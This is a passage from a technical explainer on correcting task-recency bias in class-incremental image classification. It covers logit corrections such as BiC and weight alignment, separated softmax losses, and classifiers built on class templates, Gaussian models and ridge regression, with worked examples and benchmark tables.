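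In the last of ten CIFAR-100 tasks, with a memory of 2,000 images, the balanced set would contain about 20 of the 500 original images of cows. The network could lose what it had learned from the other 480. EEIL therefore adds a temporary distillation term for the new classes, which keeps the network's outputs for those classes close to what they were at the end of the first round.

With equal counts, class frequencies no longer favor the new classes. But the network trains repeatedly on a very small set, and Masana and colleagues warn that it may overfit to exemplars that don't fully represent their classes. Retraining only the head is one way to limit this. *A Comparative Study of Calibration Methods for Imbalanced Class Incremental Learning* (2022) adopted this approach after finetuning the whole network gave lower accuracy in initial experiments. Those experiments used datasets whose classes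 differ in size, so some classes may not have enough images to fill their share of the balanced set.

### A scale and an offset for the new logits

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Large Scale Incremental Learning*, left the trained network alone and corrected its scores. Their method, Bias Correction (BiC), applies the same two numbers to the logit of every new class:

$$q_k = \begin{cases} o_k & \text{if } k \text{ is an old class} \\ \alpha\, o_k + \beta & \text{if } k \text{ is a new class} \end{cases}$$

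To find $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the learner sets aside an equal number of images from each class before training. It trains the network on the rest, freezes it, and chooses the values that give the lowest cross-entropy on the held-out images. The images must be held out because a network that has memorised its exemplars looks unbiased on those exemplars.

On CIFAR-100 split into five tasks, with 2,000 exemplars, the two-parameter correction raised final accuracy from 40.34% to 56.69%. Wu and colleagues also retrained the head on all the old and new data, which a real incremental learner could not do, and reached 60.93%. The correction therefore achieved about four fifths of the gain from retraining the head.

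The network can't learn from the held-out images. In the last of the five tasks, each old class has 25 exemplars, so holding out a tenth of them leaves only two or three per class for the correction. Holding out more lowered final accuracy to 54.31% with a fifth of the exemplars held out and to 51.17% with two fifths.

BiC also can't make up for having few exemplars. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, replay with BiC had a final accuracy of 54.68% with 2,000 exemplars and 42.46% with 500, according to *Class-incremental Learning using a Sequence of Partial Implicitly Regularized Classifiers* (2021).

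A single pair of numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, treats all old tasks alike. *Dataset Knowledge Transfer for Class-Incremental Learning without Memory* (2021) found that mean scores varied with the task in which a class arrived, so it used a separate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each task.

### Corrections that need no held-out images

Weight alignment, proposed by Zhao and colleagues, takes its correction from the head itself. It multiplies the weight vectors of all new classes by the ratio of the average lengths:

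$$\gamma = \frac{\text{mean length of the old classes' weight vectors}}{\text{mean length of the new classes' weight vectors}}$$

If the head has no bias terms, this multiplies every new logit by $\gamma$. That is equivalent to BiC with $\alpha = \gamma$ and $\beta = 0$, but there are no parameters to fit, so all exemplars remain available for training. Only the average lengths become equal, so the new classes' weight vectors can still differ in length. Setting every vector to the same length worked less well.

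The argument from Bayes' rule suggests instead subtracting the logarithm of each class's share of the training data from its logit. When all old classes have the same number of exemplars and all new classes have the same number of images, this is BiC with $\alpha = 1$ and a negative $\beta$. In the last of ten CIFAR-100 tasks, where new classes have 22.5 times as many images, $\beta$ would be about −3.1.

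The table applies both corrections to invented logits for two pictures. The weight vectors have an average length of 1.0 for old classes and 1.6 for new ones, so $\gamma$ is 0.625.

| Picture | Correction | Cat (old) | Dog (old) | Cow (new) | Horse (new) | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | None | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.5 | Cow |
| Cat | Weight alignment | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.3 | Cat |
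| Cat | Class frequency | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | −2.6 | Cat |
| Cow | None | 2.0 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 1.0 | Cow |
| Cow | Weight alignment | 2.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.6 | Cow |
| Cow | Class frequency | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.7 | −2.1 | Cat |

Both corrections fix the cat's classification, raising its probability from 0.25 to 0.55 with weight alignment and to 0.79 with the frequency correction. But the frequency correction also causes the cow to be misclassified as a cat. This happens when the new classes' scores are inflated by less than the 3.1 that the correction subtracts, as may be the case once the network has memorised its exemplars. If half of every batch had come from the memory, the correct amount to subtract would have been 2.2 by the same argument, and both predictions would have been right.

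Weight alignment also reduces large logits more than small ones, because it multiplies them (the cow's 4.8 drops by 1.8, but the cat picture's 4.0 drops by 1.5). By the frequency argument, the reduction should be the same for every picture. Multiplication would even raise a negative logit. This can't happen in the version that keeps the head's weights positive, provided that the features aren't negative either.

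### What a shift in the scores cannot repair

Weight alignment and BiC (if $\alpha$ is positive) never change the ranking among the old classes or among the new ones. If "dog" and "cat" are old classes and the network ranks "dog" above "cat" for a picture of a cat, lowering the score of the new class "cow" can only change the wrong prediction from "cow" to "dog". The gain therefore depends on how well the network already separates the old classes, which distillation helps it do.

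Zhao and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-100 in five tasks with 2,000 exemplars. The table gives final accuracy in per cent.

| Training loss | Without weight alignment | With weight alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 43.3 | 50.8 |
| Cross-entropy and distillation | 42.9 | 59.2 |

Distillation appears slightly harmful without alignment but adds 8.4 points with it. Distillation had improved the ranking of the old classes, but the high scores of the new classes had hidden the improvement. Testing distillation without correcting the bias can therefore seriously underestimate its value.

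After the last of ten tasks on ImageNet, weight alignment ranked the correct class among its five highest scores for 81.1% of test images, compared with 73.2% for BiC. The researchers attribute this partly to the exemplars that BiC must hold out. The advantage was much smaller on CIFAR-100. Averaged over all stages but the first, weight alignment's accuracy was 66.6% with five tasks and 62.6% with 20, compared with 65.1% and 62.1% for BiC. EEIL beat both with 20 tasks, at 63.4%.

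### Stored prediction statistics

IL2M, a method by Belouadah and Popescu from 2019, corrects each old class separately. When a class is new, the learner records the average probability that the network gives it on its own images. After a later task, it measures this average again on the exemplars. If the network's top prediction for a test image is a new class, IL2M multiplies the probability of each old class $k$ by

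$$\frac{\bar{y}_k^{\,p}}{\bar{y}_k^{\,t}} \times \frac{\bar{y}^{\,t}}{\bar{y}^{\,p}}$$

Here $\bar{y}_k^{\,p}$ is the average recorded when class $k$ was new, and $\bar{y}_k^{\,t}$ is its present value. The second fraction compares the average over the newest task's classes with the average over the classes that arrived with $k$, recorded when they were new, in case the network is generally more confident now than it was then.

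Suppose the average for cats has fallen from 0.8 to 0.4, while the averages for the two tasks are 0.9 and 0.8. The factor is (0.8 / 0.4) × (0.9 / 0.8) = 2.25. If a picture has a probability of 0.5 for "cow" and 0.3 for "cat", its corrected score for "cat" is 0.3 × 2.25 ≈ 0.68, which is higher than the 0.5 for "cow", so the prediction becomes "cat".

IL2M leaves predictions of old classes unchanged, on the grounds that imbalance doesn't affect them. It needs only a few stored numbers and, unlike weight alignment, can change the order of the old classes. Its likely weakness is that it measures the present averages on training images. If the network has memorised the stored cat images and still gives them an average probability of 0.98, the factor in this example drops to 0.92, and the method lowers the score for "cat" even though new pictures of cats may need a higher one.

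### A head without lengths or constants

The methods so far let the bias develop and then remove it. Hou and colleagues, who had found longer weight vectors and larger constants for new classes, built a head that has neither. In their method, LUCIR, the logit depends only on the angle $\theta_k$ between the features and the class's weight vector:

$$o_k(x) = \eta \cos \theta_k$$

The learned number $\eta$ is the same for all classes and controls how sharply the probabilities differ. LUCIR adds a distillation term that penalises changes in the direction of an image's features. It also has a margin loss, which the survey by Masana and colleagues writes as

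$$\sum_{k} \max\left( m - \cos\theta_y + \cos\theta_k,\; 0 \right)$$

where $y$ is the correct class, $m$ is the required margin, and the sum runs over the classes most similar to the image. With a margin of 0.5 and cosines of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.4 for "cow", the loss is 0.2. Training continues to separate the two until their cosines differ by 0.5. This addresses inter-task confusion, which a scale or an offset can't do.

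The cosine head removes the easiest way to produce a bias, but the loss still rewards one. If $\eta$ is 20, a bonus of 3.1 requires a difference in cosine of only 0.16, which the network can produce by turning weight vectors or moving features. Zhao and colleagues tested a related idea, fixing the length of the weight vectors during training. It reached only 46.0% in the five-task experiment, compared with 59.2% for alignment after training. They argue that when training can't adjust the lengths, the bias moves into the feature extractor, where it is harder to correct because all classes share it. Their test did not include LUCIR's other two terms, so the result may not hold for the full method.

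### Separate softmaxes for old and new classes

*SS-IL* (Ahn, Kwak and colleagues, 2020) changed which classes compete in the loss. Its separated softmax includes only old classes for an exemplar and, like the current-class loss, only new classes for a new image. As a result, pictures of cows, a new class, no longer push down the score of "cat", an old one.

They combined this with two other changes. Every batch contains a guaranteed number of exemplars, between 16 and 64 for every 128 new images. Distillation compares classes only within each earlier task, because the previous network was itself biased toward the task it had learned last. For example, it assigned most images of the ninth task to classes of the eighth. Distillation over all old classes together would pass this preference on to the new network.

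The first comparison used ImageNet in ten tasks. The table gives average incremental accuracy in per cent for three memory sizes.

| Method | 5,000 exemplars | 10,000 exemplars | 20,000 exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning with exemplars | 38.1 | 45.8 | 53.5 |
| IL2M | 41.9 | 48.4 | 55.3 |
| EEIL | 55.2 | 55.6 | 56.0 |
| BiC | 51.3 | 56.4 | 60.5 |
| SS-IL | 63.5 | 64.5 | 65.2 |

EEIL does better than BiC with the smallest memory and worse with larger ones, which is plausible because BiC has almost nothing to hold out with five exemplars per class. SS-IL leads by a wide margin at every memory size, but the methods also differ in their training schedules and distillation. Ahn and colleagues ran a second comparison with 20,000 exemplars in which the corrections used the same training settings.

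| Correction | Distillation over all old classes | Distillation within each task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 56.8 |
| Balanced finetuning, as in EEIL | 63.6 | 64.8 |
| Scale and offset, as in BiC | 63.3 | 63.8 |
| Separated softmax with guaranteed exemplars | 64.5 | 65.3 |

The lead over balanced finetuning shrinks from 9.2 points to 0.5 when both use distillation within each task. Most of the difference in the first table therefore came from something other than the separated softmax. Using a correction added seven to ten points, and it mattered little which of the three was used.

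Surprisingly, without the separated softmax, the guaranteed exemplars lowered accuracy and left predictions strongly biased toward new classes. The network probably memorised them. With 32 exemplars for every 128 new images and a memory of 10,000, it sees each exemplar about three times for every pass over the new data. It can soon fit the exemplars perfectly, after which they do little to counter the bias toward new classes.

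Like the current-class loss, the separated softmax doesn't determine how high the new logits should be relative to the old ones. Distillation within each task doesn't determine this either. The method probably works anyway because the same optimiser trains both groups in a similar way, so their scores end up on similar scales, though the loss doesn't guarantee this.

### Protecting old classes only from new images

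ER-ACE closes this gap by treating new images and exemplars differently. It is the method from *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning*, designed for streams in which the learner sees each new image once. An incoming image competes only among the classes in the incoming batch, but an exemplar competes among all classes seen so far:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} = -\log \frac{\exp(o_y)}{\sum_{j \in C^{\text{in}}} \exp(o_j)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{memory}} = -\log \frac{\exp(o_y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N^t} \exp(o_j)}$$

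where $C^{\text{in}}$ is the set of classes in the incoming batch. A picture of a cow can't lower the score of "cat", while a stored picture of a cat can still lower the score of "cow". The exemplars must therefore set the boundary between old and new classes by themselves. ER-ACE may also limit the damage to the features, which no later offset could undo.

The labels trick is simpler because it applies the same rule to new and stored images, letting only the classes in the current batch compete. An old class with no exemplar in the batch does not have its scores pushed down, but one with an exemplar competes with the new classes as usual. The trick gives more protection when batches are small and there are many old classes, because most old classes are then absent at any given step. As batches grow, it approaches ordinary cross-entropy.

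### Adjusting the logits during training

Logit-adjusted softmax moves the frequency correction into the loss. Instead of subtracting the logarithm of the class frequency after training, the method in *Online Continual Learning via Logit Adjusted Softmax* adds it during training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LAS}} = -\log \frac{\exp(o_y + \tau \log \pi_y)}{\sum_j \exp(o_j + \tau \log \pi_j)}$$

At test time, the network uses $o_k$ alone. With $\tau = 1$, the added term supplies the advantage of the frequent classes during training, so the network's own logits don't have to include it.

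An example with two classes shows how the adjustment changes the gradient. Suppose "cow" is 22.5 times as frequent as "cat" and the network gives both a logit of 0. Under ordinary cross-entropy, each picture of a cow lowers the "cat" logit by 0.5 (in units of the learning rate) and each picture of a cat raises it by 0.5. Since cows are more common, the "cat" logit falls overall. With the adjustment, a picture of a cow lowers it by only 1/23.5, or 0.043, and a picture of a cat raises it by 22.5/23.5, or 0.957. Over 22.5 cows and one cat, the two effects cancel exactly.

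By default, the method counts class frequencies over a single batch of 32 incoming images and 32 exemplars. A class missing from the batch has a frequency of zero, so it drops out of the sum. With these settings, the method is the labels trick plus a correction for how often each class appears in the batch.

The experiments used single passes over the data. The table gives final accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks.

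| Method | 500 exemplars | 1,000 exemplars | 2,000 exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience replay | 12.9 | 16.5 | 19.8 |
| SS-IL | 19.2 | 21.5 | 24.2 |
| ER-ACE | 18.6 | 22.5 | 25.0 |
| Logit-adjusted softmax | 20.1 | 25.7 | 27.0 |

Plain replay assigned about 38% of test images to the last task, although only 10% came from it. The adjusted loss brought the distribution of predictions close to the true one, and training took only 7% longer. On ImageNet, with 100 classes used for pretraining and the other 900 learned in 90 tasks, accuracy was 39.3% with the adjusted loss, 33.4% with ER-ACE and 31.8% with plain replay.

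In further tests on CIFAR-100 with 2,000 exemplars, however, a variant that forgot less than the standard version was also less accurate. Much like ER-ACE, it almost completely stopped frequent classes from lowering the scores of rare ones. Its forgetting score was 2.7 points and its accuracy 22.7%, compared with 10.7 points and 27.0% for the standard version. Protecting rare classes too much evidently keeps a network from learning the boundary between old and new classes.

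Another variant used overall class frequencies in the stream and the memory instead of counts from the current batch. If the only problem were a bonus for frequent classes, the overall frequencies should have worked at least as well, but accuracy was only 22.1%. The researchers suggest that short-term frequencies matter more when a network learns online. Leaving absent classes out of the loss may also contribute to the gain, and a comparison with the plain labels trick would show how much.

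### Less bias does not always mean higher accuracy

Masana and colleagues implemented iCaRL and four of the methods above in one framework. They compared all five to finetuning with exemplars on CIFAR-100 split into five tasks, using a ResNet-32 trained from scratch and 2,000 exemplars chosen by herding. They also examined the confusion matrices.

| Method | Final accuracy | Remaining task-recency bias |
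|---|---|---|
| Finetuning with exemplars | 40.9% | Clear |
| iCaRL | 43.5% | Mostly removed |
| IL2M | 45.6% | Mostly removed |
| BiC | 45.7% | Reversed: too many predictions of old tasks |
| LUCIR | 47.3% | Still present, but more gradual |
| EEIL | 47.6% | Reduced, but still present |

All the methods beat finetuning with exemplars, which doesn't correct the bias. But the two most accurate, EEIL and LUCIR, still favored recent tasks, and the three that corrected the bias more thoroughly were less accurate.

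This is possible because the bias depends on how many images the network assigns to each task, while accuracy depends on whether those assignments are correct. As a hypothetical example, two networks are each tested on 100 old and 100 new images.

| Network | Old images assigned to old classes | New images assigned to new classes | All images assigned to new classes | Images assigned to the correct group |
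|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 95 | 135 | 155 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 100 | 140 |

Network B has no overall preference for new classes because its 30 errors in each direction cancel out. Network A is clearly biased but separates the two groups better. A small offset would probably improve A further but would not help B, whose errors come from confusing the two groups rather than from the level of its scores.

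The five methods differ in much more than how they correct the scores. EEIL's balanced training can change the whole network, and LUCIR's margin loss pushes similar classes apart. IL2M only multiplies probabilities, and its confusion matrix seems to contain more errors between tasks. iCaRL avoids the head's bias by not using the head at test time, but its accuracy depends on how well the exemplars' average features represent the classes.

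Masana and colleagues attribute BiC's overcorrection to the few images available for fitting $\alpha$ and $\beta$. With two or three held-out images per class, an unrepresentative sample can easily make the correction too strong. BiC also trains on fewer exemplars than the other methods, which lowers accuracy whether or not the correction is right.

The five methods differ by only 4.1 points from lowest to highest, and their ranking changes between experiments. With ten tasks, BiC reached 42.9% and EEIL 42.1%. On ImageNet in 25 tasks with 20 exemplars per class, BiC came first with 32.4%, and plain finetuning with exemplars beat both IL2M and LUCIR. When each task came from a different image collection, such as flowers, cars or aircraft, no method was clearly better than plain finetuning with exemplars. The researchers think correcting the bias helped little there because inter-task confusion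 was the main problem.

BiC's 45.7% is also 11 points below the 56.69% that Wu and colleagues reported with the same division of classes, type of network and memory size. Replay without distillation or correction scored about the same in both studies, 39.83% in theirs and 40.9% in the survey, so the baselines don't explain the gap. The survey averaged over ten class orders, while Wu and colleagues used one fixed order. The survey also reserved a tenth of the training data for validation and chose settings without using data from later tasks.

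Distillation, which BiC relies on, may also be part of the reason. In the survey's ten-task experiments, it lowered the accuracy of replay from 37.9% to 30.8%. The drop in accuracy without correction isn't surprising given what Zhao and colleagues found, but distillation that is too strong can also prevent a network from learning new classes. So neither figure for BiC is a reliable estimate of the effect of the correction alone.

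### What current systems have kept

As of 2026, these methods serve mainly as baselines or as components of larger systems. They are easiest to recognise in online learning with replay. In 2026, Khawand and Colliaux tested several of them on CIFAR-100, split into 20 tasks, with a single pass over the data. They used both ordinary gradient descent and natural gradient descent, which adjusts each step according to how much it would change the network's predictions. The table gives final accuracy in per cent for experience replay.

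| Correction | Ordinary, 1,000 exemplars | Ordinary, 10,000 exemplars | Natural, 1,000 exemplars | Natural, 10,000 exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1 | 21.8 | 11.4 | 23.9 |
| Labels trick | 17.0 | 22.5 | 19.4 | 27.3 |
| Separated softmax | 16.9 | 25.5 | 20.3 | 33.0 |
| Balanced finetuning | 14.6 | 36.8 | 13.7 | 39.9 |

The best correction depends on the size of the memory. With ten exemplars per class, changing the loss works better than balanced finetuning. With 100 per class, balanced finetuning is far ahead, and its 39.9% comes closest to joint training's 49.7%. But that memory holds a fifth of the training data, which is a lot for an incremental learner.

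Part of this gain probably comes from the extra training rather than from correcting bias. In online learning, the network has seen each new image only once, so any additional training helps. A-GEM, which normally uses its exemplars only to block harmful updates, rose from 5.6% to 24.2% when the researchers added balanced finetuning with 10,000 exemplars and ordinary gradient descent. Some of that increase must come from training on the exemplars directly.

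This version of balanced finetuning is often called the review trick. *New Insights on Relieving Task-Recency Bias for Online Class Incremental Learning* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a simplified form of EEIL's second round. The paper plots the head's average weights and logits for replay with and without the trick, using 5,000 exemplars on CIFAR-100. The new classes had higher values than the old ones, and the gap widened as tasks accumulated. Liang and colleagues still kept the trick in their own method and combined it with a loss that gives more weight to images with uncertain predictions.

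In offline learning with exemplars, some methods that Ma and Zhu tested in 2026 still rescale the head, while their own Temporal-Adjusted Loss corrects the imbalance during training. Many systems that start from a pretrained network keep no exemplars and leave old classes out of the loss, so nothing trains the scores of different tasks to be comparable. Xu and colleagues found that putting these scores on a common scale isn't always enough.

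Some recent work discards the trained head at test time instead of correcting it. *SPARS* (Aldaajani, Hakami and Thafar, 2026) argues that corrections to a network's outputs compensate for the bias without removing its causes. Its system uses the head during training but classifies test images by the mean and spread of each class's features. The paper reports a 6% improvement over the strongest baselines on Tiny ImageNet, but the system also protects important weights in a new way, so the change of classifier may account for only part of the gain.

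## Classifying by comparison with class templates

A classifier can avoid the bias of a trained head by replacing the head with a stored summary of each class, such as the average features of its images. It assigns a test image to the class whose summary fits best. Pictures of cows are used only to compute the summary for "cow", so they do not affect the one for "cat".

### The nearest mean of exemplars

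iCaRL trains a head along with the features but ignores it at test time. It averages the features of each class's exemplars and chooses the class with the nearest average:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_k \lVert f(x) - \mu_k \rVert, \qquad \mu_k = \frac{1}{|P_k|} \sum_{p \in P_k} f(p)$$

Here $P_k$ is the set of exemplars of class $k$. Suppose the network has only two features. Three stored cats have features (5, 1), (4, 2) and (3, 0), so their mean is (4, 1). Three stored cows have features (1, 4), (2, 5) and (0, 3), so their mean is (1, 4). A test picture at (3, 2) lies 1.4 from the cat mean and 2.8 from the cow mean, so the prediction is "cat". Averaging the features of 500 cows instead of three would make the cow mean more accurate, but it wouldn't move it closer to the cat mean.

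iCaRL also scales all features and means to length one, which the example leaves out. The nearest mean is then the one with the largest product $\mu_k^{\top} f(x)$, so the classifier is still a linear head. Its weight vectors all have the same length, as in LUCIR's cosine head, but they come from averaging rather than from gradient steps. As Rebuffi and colleagues point out, they also follow the features. When the feature extractor changes, iCaRL passes the stored images through it again and gets up-to-date means, whereas the weight vectors of a trained head may no longer fit.

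To measure the effect, they compared three classification rules using features learned in the same way. The table gives average incremental accuracy on CIFAR-100 in per cent. The rule in the last column needs all the old images, so a real incremental learner couldn't use it.

| Classes per task | Trained head | Mean of exemplars | Mean of all training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36.6 | 57.0 | 59.3 |
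| 5 | 50.9 | 61.2 | 62.1 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 64.1 | 64.5 |
| 20 | 65.6 | 67.2 | 67.5 |
| 50 | 68.2 | 68.6 | 68.7 |

The exemplar means help most when tasks are small, because the features then change many times. Using them instead of the true means lowers accuracy by at most 2.3 points, so a few well-chosen images are enough to approximate a class's mean. iCaRL's predictions were spread almost evenly over early and late classes.

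Bias can still enter through the features, as iCaRL's gains from the Temporal-Adjusted Loss suggest.

### One generative model per class

A generative model can describe a class in more detail than a mean can. It estimates $P(x \mid y)$, the probability of drawing the image $x$ from class $y$. By the earlier argument from Bayes' rule, a trained head learns logits of the form $\log P(x \mid y) + \log \pi_y$, where only the second term depends on how common the class was in recent training data. A generative classifier estimates the first term and sets the second separately, for example to the same value for every class.

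In their 2021 work on generative classifiers, van de Ven and colleagues trained a separate variational autoencoder for each class. A variational autoencoder is a pair of networks, one that compresses an image into a short code and one that reconstructs the image from the code. Each autoencoder trained only on its own class, so learning "cow" couldn't damage the model of "cat". The order of the classes made no difference, even if images of different classes arrived mixed together.

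The researchers describe this as turning a class-incremental problem into a task-incremental one. Each class is its own task, and during training the label always shows which model to update. At test time, the models' scores must still be comparable. In principle they should be, because a probability density, unlike a trained logit, has a fixed total over all possible images, so a model can't raise its score for every image at once.

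The method is slow at test time. To estimate $P(x \mid y)$, it draws 10,000 random codes for each class, so with 100 classes it needs a million reconstructions per image. With a single code per class, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 49.55% to 45.02%.

Generative models can also supply artificial images for replay, but this worked less well. A softmax classifier trained on images or features drawn from the same autoencoders reached only 33.84% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, where the generated images looked poor, it reached 13.71%, compared with 56.03% for the generative classifier. A model can evidently rank the classes well enough without producing realistic images.

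### Gaussian classifiers

Between a mean and an autoencoder lies the Gaussian distribution, which describes a class by its mean $\mu_k$ and its covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$. The covariance records how much each feature varies within the class and how the features vary together. If all classes are equally common, the quadratic discriminant chooses the class with the highest score

$$\delta_k(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2} \log |\Sigma_k| - \tfrac{1}{2} (f(x) - \mu_k)^{\top} \Sigma_k^{-1} (f(x) - \mu_k)$$

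The product in the second term is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image lies from the mean relative to the class's spread. Linear discriminant analysis uses one covariance matrix for all classes, which makes the boundaries between classes straight.

For example, cats might have a mean of 2 and a variance of 4 on a single feature, and cows a mean of 6 and a variance of 0.25. A picture at 4.5 is closer to the cow mean, but it is 3 standard deviations from the cow mean and only 1.25 standard deviations from the cat mean. The quadratic scores are −1.47 for "cat" and −3.81 for "cow", so the quadratic classifier predicts "cat", whereas linear discriminant analysis would predict "cow".

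Van de Ven and colleagues compared their method with a streaming version of linear discriminant analysis, which updates the class means and shared covariance as images arrive. The table gives final accuracy in per cent. CORe50 contains video frames of ten kinds of objects.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CORe50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | None | None | On CIFAR-10 | On ImageNet |
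| Labels trick | 32.46 | 18.43 | 23.68 | 42.59 |
| Linear discriminant | 87.30 | 38.35 | 44.49 | 70.80 |
| Autoencoder per class | 93.79 | 56.03 | 49.55 | 70.81 |
| Joint training | 98.23 | 82.07 | 54.08 | 71.85 |

On CIFAR-10, the linear discriminant worked directly on pixels, without pretraining, and scored 44 points below joint training. On CORe50, it used features pretrained on ImageNet and was only one point behind. Class summaries can be simpler when the features are more useful from the start.

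The quadratic discriminant can do considerably better than the linear one when features are less orderly. Aldaajani and colleagues tested both in SPARS, the 2026 system that discards its trained head. The quadratic discriminant's average incremental accuracy was 17.75 points higher on CIFAR-10, and it led by about eight points on Tiny ImageNet from the third task on.

They suggest that its curved boundaries cope better with features that drift. But boundaries calculated from old statistics don't move when the features do, and they don't mention updating these statistics. A simpler explanation is that the classes differ in how their features vary. SPARS also freezes important weights and trains the feature extractor with a learning rate of only 0.00001, which probably keeps the drift small.

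A ResNet-18 produces 512 features, so a covariance matrix estimated from 500 images of a class has no inverse, which the formula requires. The usual fix, called shrinkage, adds a constant to the diagonal.

### Ridge regression on frozen features

McDonnell, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *RanPAC*, took a pretrained vision transformer, froze it and fitted the head with ridge regression instead of gradient descent. Let $h_i$ be the features of training image $i$, and let $y_i$ be a list with a 1 for its class and 0 for every other class. Ridge regression finds the weights $W$ that minimise

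$$\sum_i \lVert y_i - W^{\top} h_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

where $\lambda$ discourages large weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives an exact solution:

$$W = (G + \lambda I)^{-1} C, \qquad G = \sum_i h_i h_i^{\top}, \qquad C = \sum_i h_i y_i^{\top}$$

Each column of $C$ is the sum of the features of one class, so it serves as the class's template. The matrix $G$ records how strongly the features occur together across all images.

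Suppose there is one training image per class, with features (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "dog" and (1, 1) for "cow", and $\lambda$ is zero. Multiplying the features of a new picture at (1, 0) by the templates gives scores of 1 for both "cat" and "cow", because the two templates share a feature. With all three images included,

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G^{-1} = \frac{1}{3} \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

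The weight vectors become (2/3, −1/3) for "cat", (−1/3, 2/3) for "dog" and (1/3, 1/3) for "cow". The picture now scores 2/3 for "cat" and 1/3 for "cow", which breaks the tie.

Before the cow image was added, $G$ was the identity matrix and the weight vector for "cat" was (1, 0). Adding the cow image changed that vector to (2/3, −1/3), although the learner did not revisit the cat image. The cat image still counts as a negative example for "cow" because its features remain in $G$. Ridge regression therefore compares classes from different tasks, which the current-class loss never does, and it needs no stored images.

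RanPAC also expands the features before fitting the head. It multiplies the transformer's 768 features by a matrix of random numbers to get 10,000 new ones, then sets negative values to zero. Each new feature combines many of the old ones, so a linear head can use interactions between them. The expansion didn't help without setting negative values to zero. The matrix never changes, so it can't cause forgetting.

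### Why class order drops out

With frozen features, an image adds the same $h_i h_i^{\top}$ to $G$ and the same $h_i y_i^{\top}$ to $C$ whenever it arrives, and the order of addition does not change the totals. For a given $\lambda$, the final $W$ is therefore the same for every class order and division into tasks, and equals the result of fitting the head to all the data at once. The same applies to class means and a shared covariance matrix if the learner computes them from all the training images.

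This is stronger than the absence of recency bias, because a class gets exactly the same weights whether it arrives first or last. The number of images per class can still matter, since $C$ contains sums rather than averages and a class with more images contributes more. But each class contributes all of its images, not just the 22 that remain in a small memory.

The result holds only for the final classifier. Average incremental accuracy still depends on the order, which determines the classes tested at each earlier stage. RanPAC also isn't perfectly invariant in practice, because it chooses $\lambda$ after each task by testing 17 values on held-out images from that task alone.

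McDonnell and colleagues tested the prediction with three random seeds, each with a different class order and random matrix. When the transformer was not adapted, final accuracy was identical across seeds on datasets with the same number of images in every class, and almost identical on the others. The small differences may partly come from their accuracy measure, which averages over tasks and so depends on how classes of unequal size are divided among tasks. By contrast, *The Lie of the Average* (Lai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a gap of up to 20 points between the easiest and hardest class orders for another method that uses a pretrained network.

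The full version of RanPAC gives up some of this invariance for higher accuracy. It adapts the transformer to the first task by training a small number of added weights, then freezes all the network's weights. The features therefore depend on which classes are in the first task and how many there are. On ImageNet-R, final accuracy was 79.9% with five tasks, 77.9% with ten and 74.5% with 20, compared with 71.8% without adaptation. With fewer tasks, the first one contains more classes and so gives a better sample of the later ones. Results also varied more across seeds with adaptation.

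### How old summaries go stale

If the features keep changing after the first task, the stored sums and means no longer match them. In the two-feature example, suppose training on foxes raises the second feature by 3 for all old classes. The test picture of a cat then moves from (3, 2) to (3, 5), and the true cat mean moves from (4, 1) to (4, 4). The fox mean, computed with the new features, is (3, 7).

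| Class | Distance with stored old means | Distance with recomputed old means |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Cow | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Fox (new) | 2.0 | 2.0 |

With the stored means, the prediction is "fox". Only the newest class has an up-to-date mean, so drift tends to favour recent classes, as *Revisiting Prototype Rehearsal for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2026) and *Two-Way Is Better Than One* note. iCaRL can recompute its means from the images it stores, but a learner without exemplars has no old images to recompute them from.

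The covariance matrices can also add a recency bias. Rypeść, Trzciński and colleagues (2024), in *Task-recency bias strikes back*, trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on ImageNet-Subset in ten tasks. The features varied in more directions after each task. The stored covariance matrices of early classes therefore had almost no variance in many directions, and their inverses had very large entries. If an image differs from a class mean by 0.5 in some direction, this adds 25 to the squared Mahalanobis distance when the class's variance there is 0.01, but only 1 when it is 0.25. Images therefore appeared too far from early classes, even though the classifier had no trained head.

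AdaGauss adds a loss that keeps the features varying in every direction. With this loss, the covariance matrices had full rank after every task. Replacing the loss with shrinkage lowered final accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 46.1% to 40.2%.

### Moving the old summaries

A learner can't observe how the features of old images have drifted, but it can pass the current task's images through both the old and the new extractor. *Semantic Drift Compensation for Class-Incremental Learning* (2020) introduced the idea of moving each old mean by the average drift of the current images near it:

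$$\hat{\mu}_k = \mu_k + \frac{\sum_i w_i \left( f^{\text{new}}(x_i) - f^{\text{old}}(x_i) \right)}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \exp\left( -\frac{\lVert f^{\text{old}}(x_i) - \mu_k \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} \right)$$

The constant $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Suppose one fox picture, which lay close to the cat mean, has a weight of 0.9 and moved by (0, 3.2), while a more distant one has a weight of 0.1 and moved by (1, 1). The weighted average is (0.1, 2.98), which moves the cat mean from (4, 1) to about (4.1, 4.0). The test picture is then 1.5 away from the cat mean, and the prediction is "cat" again.

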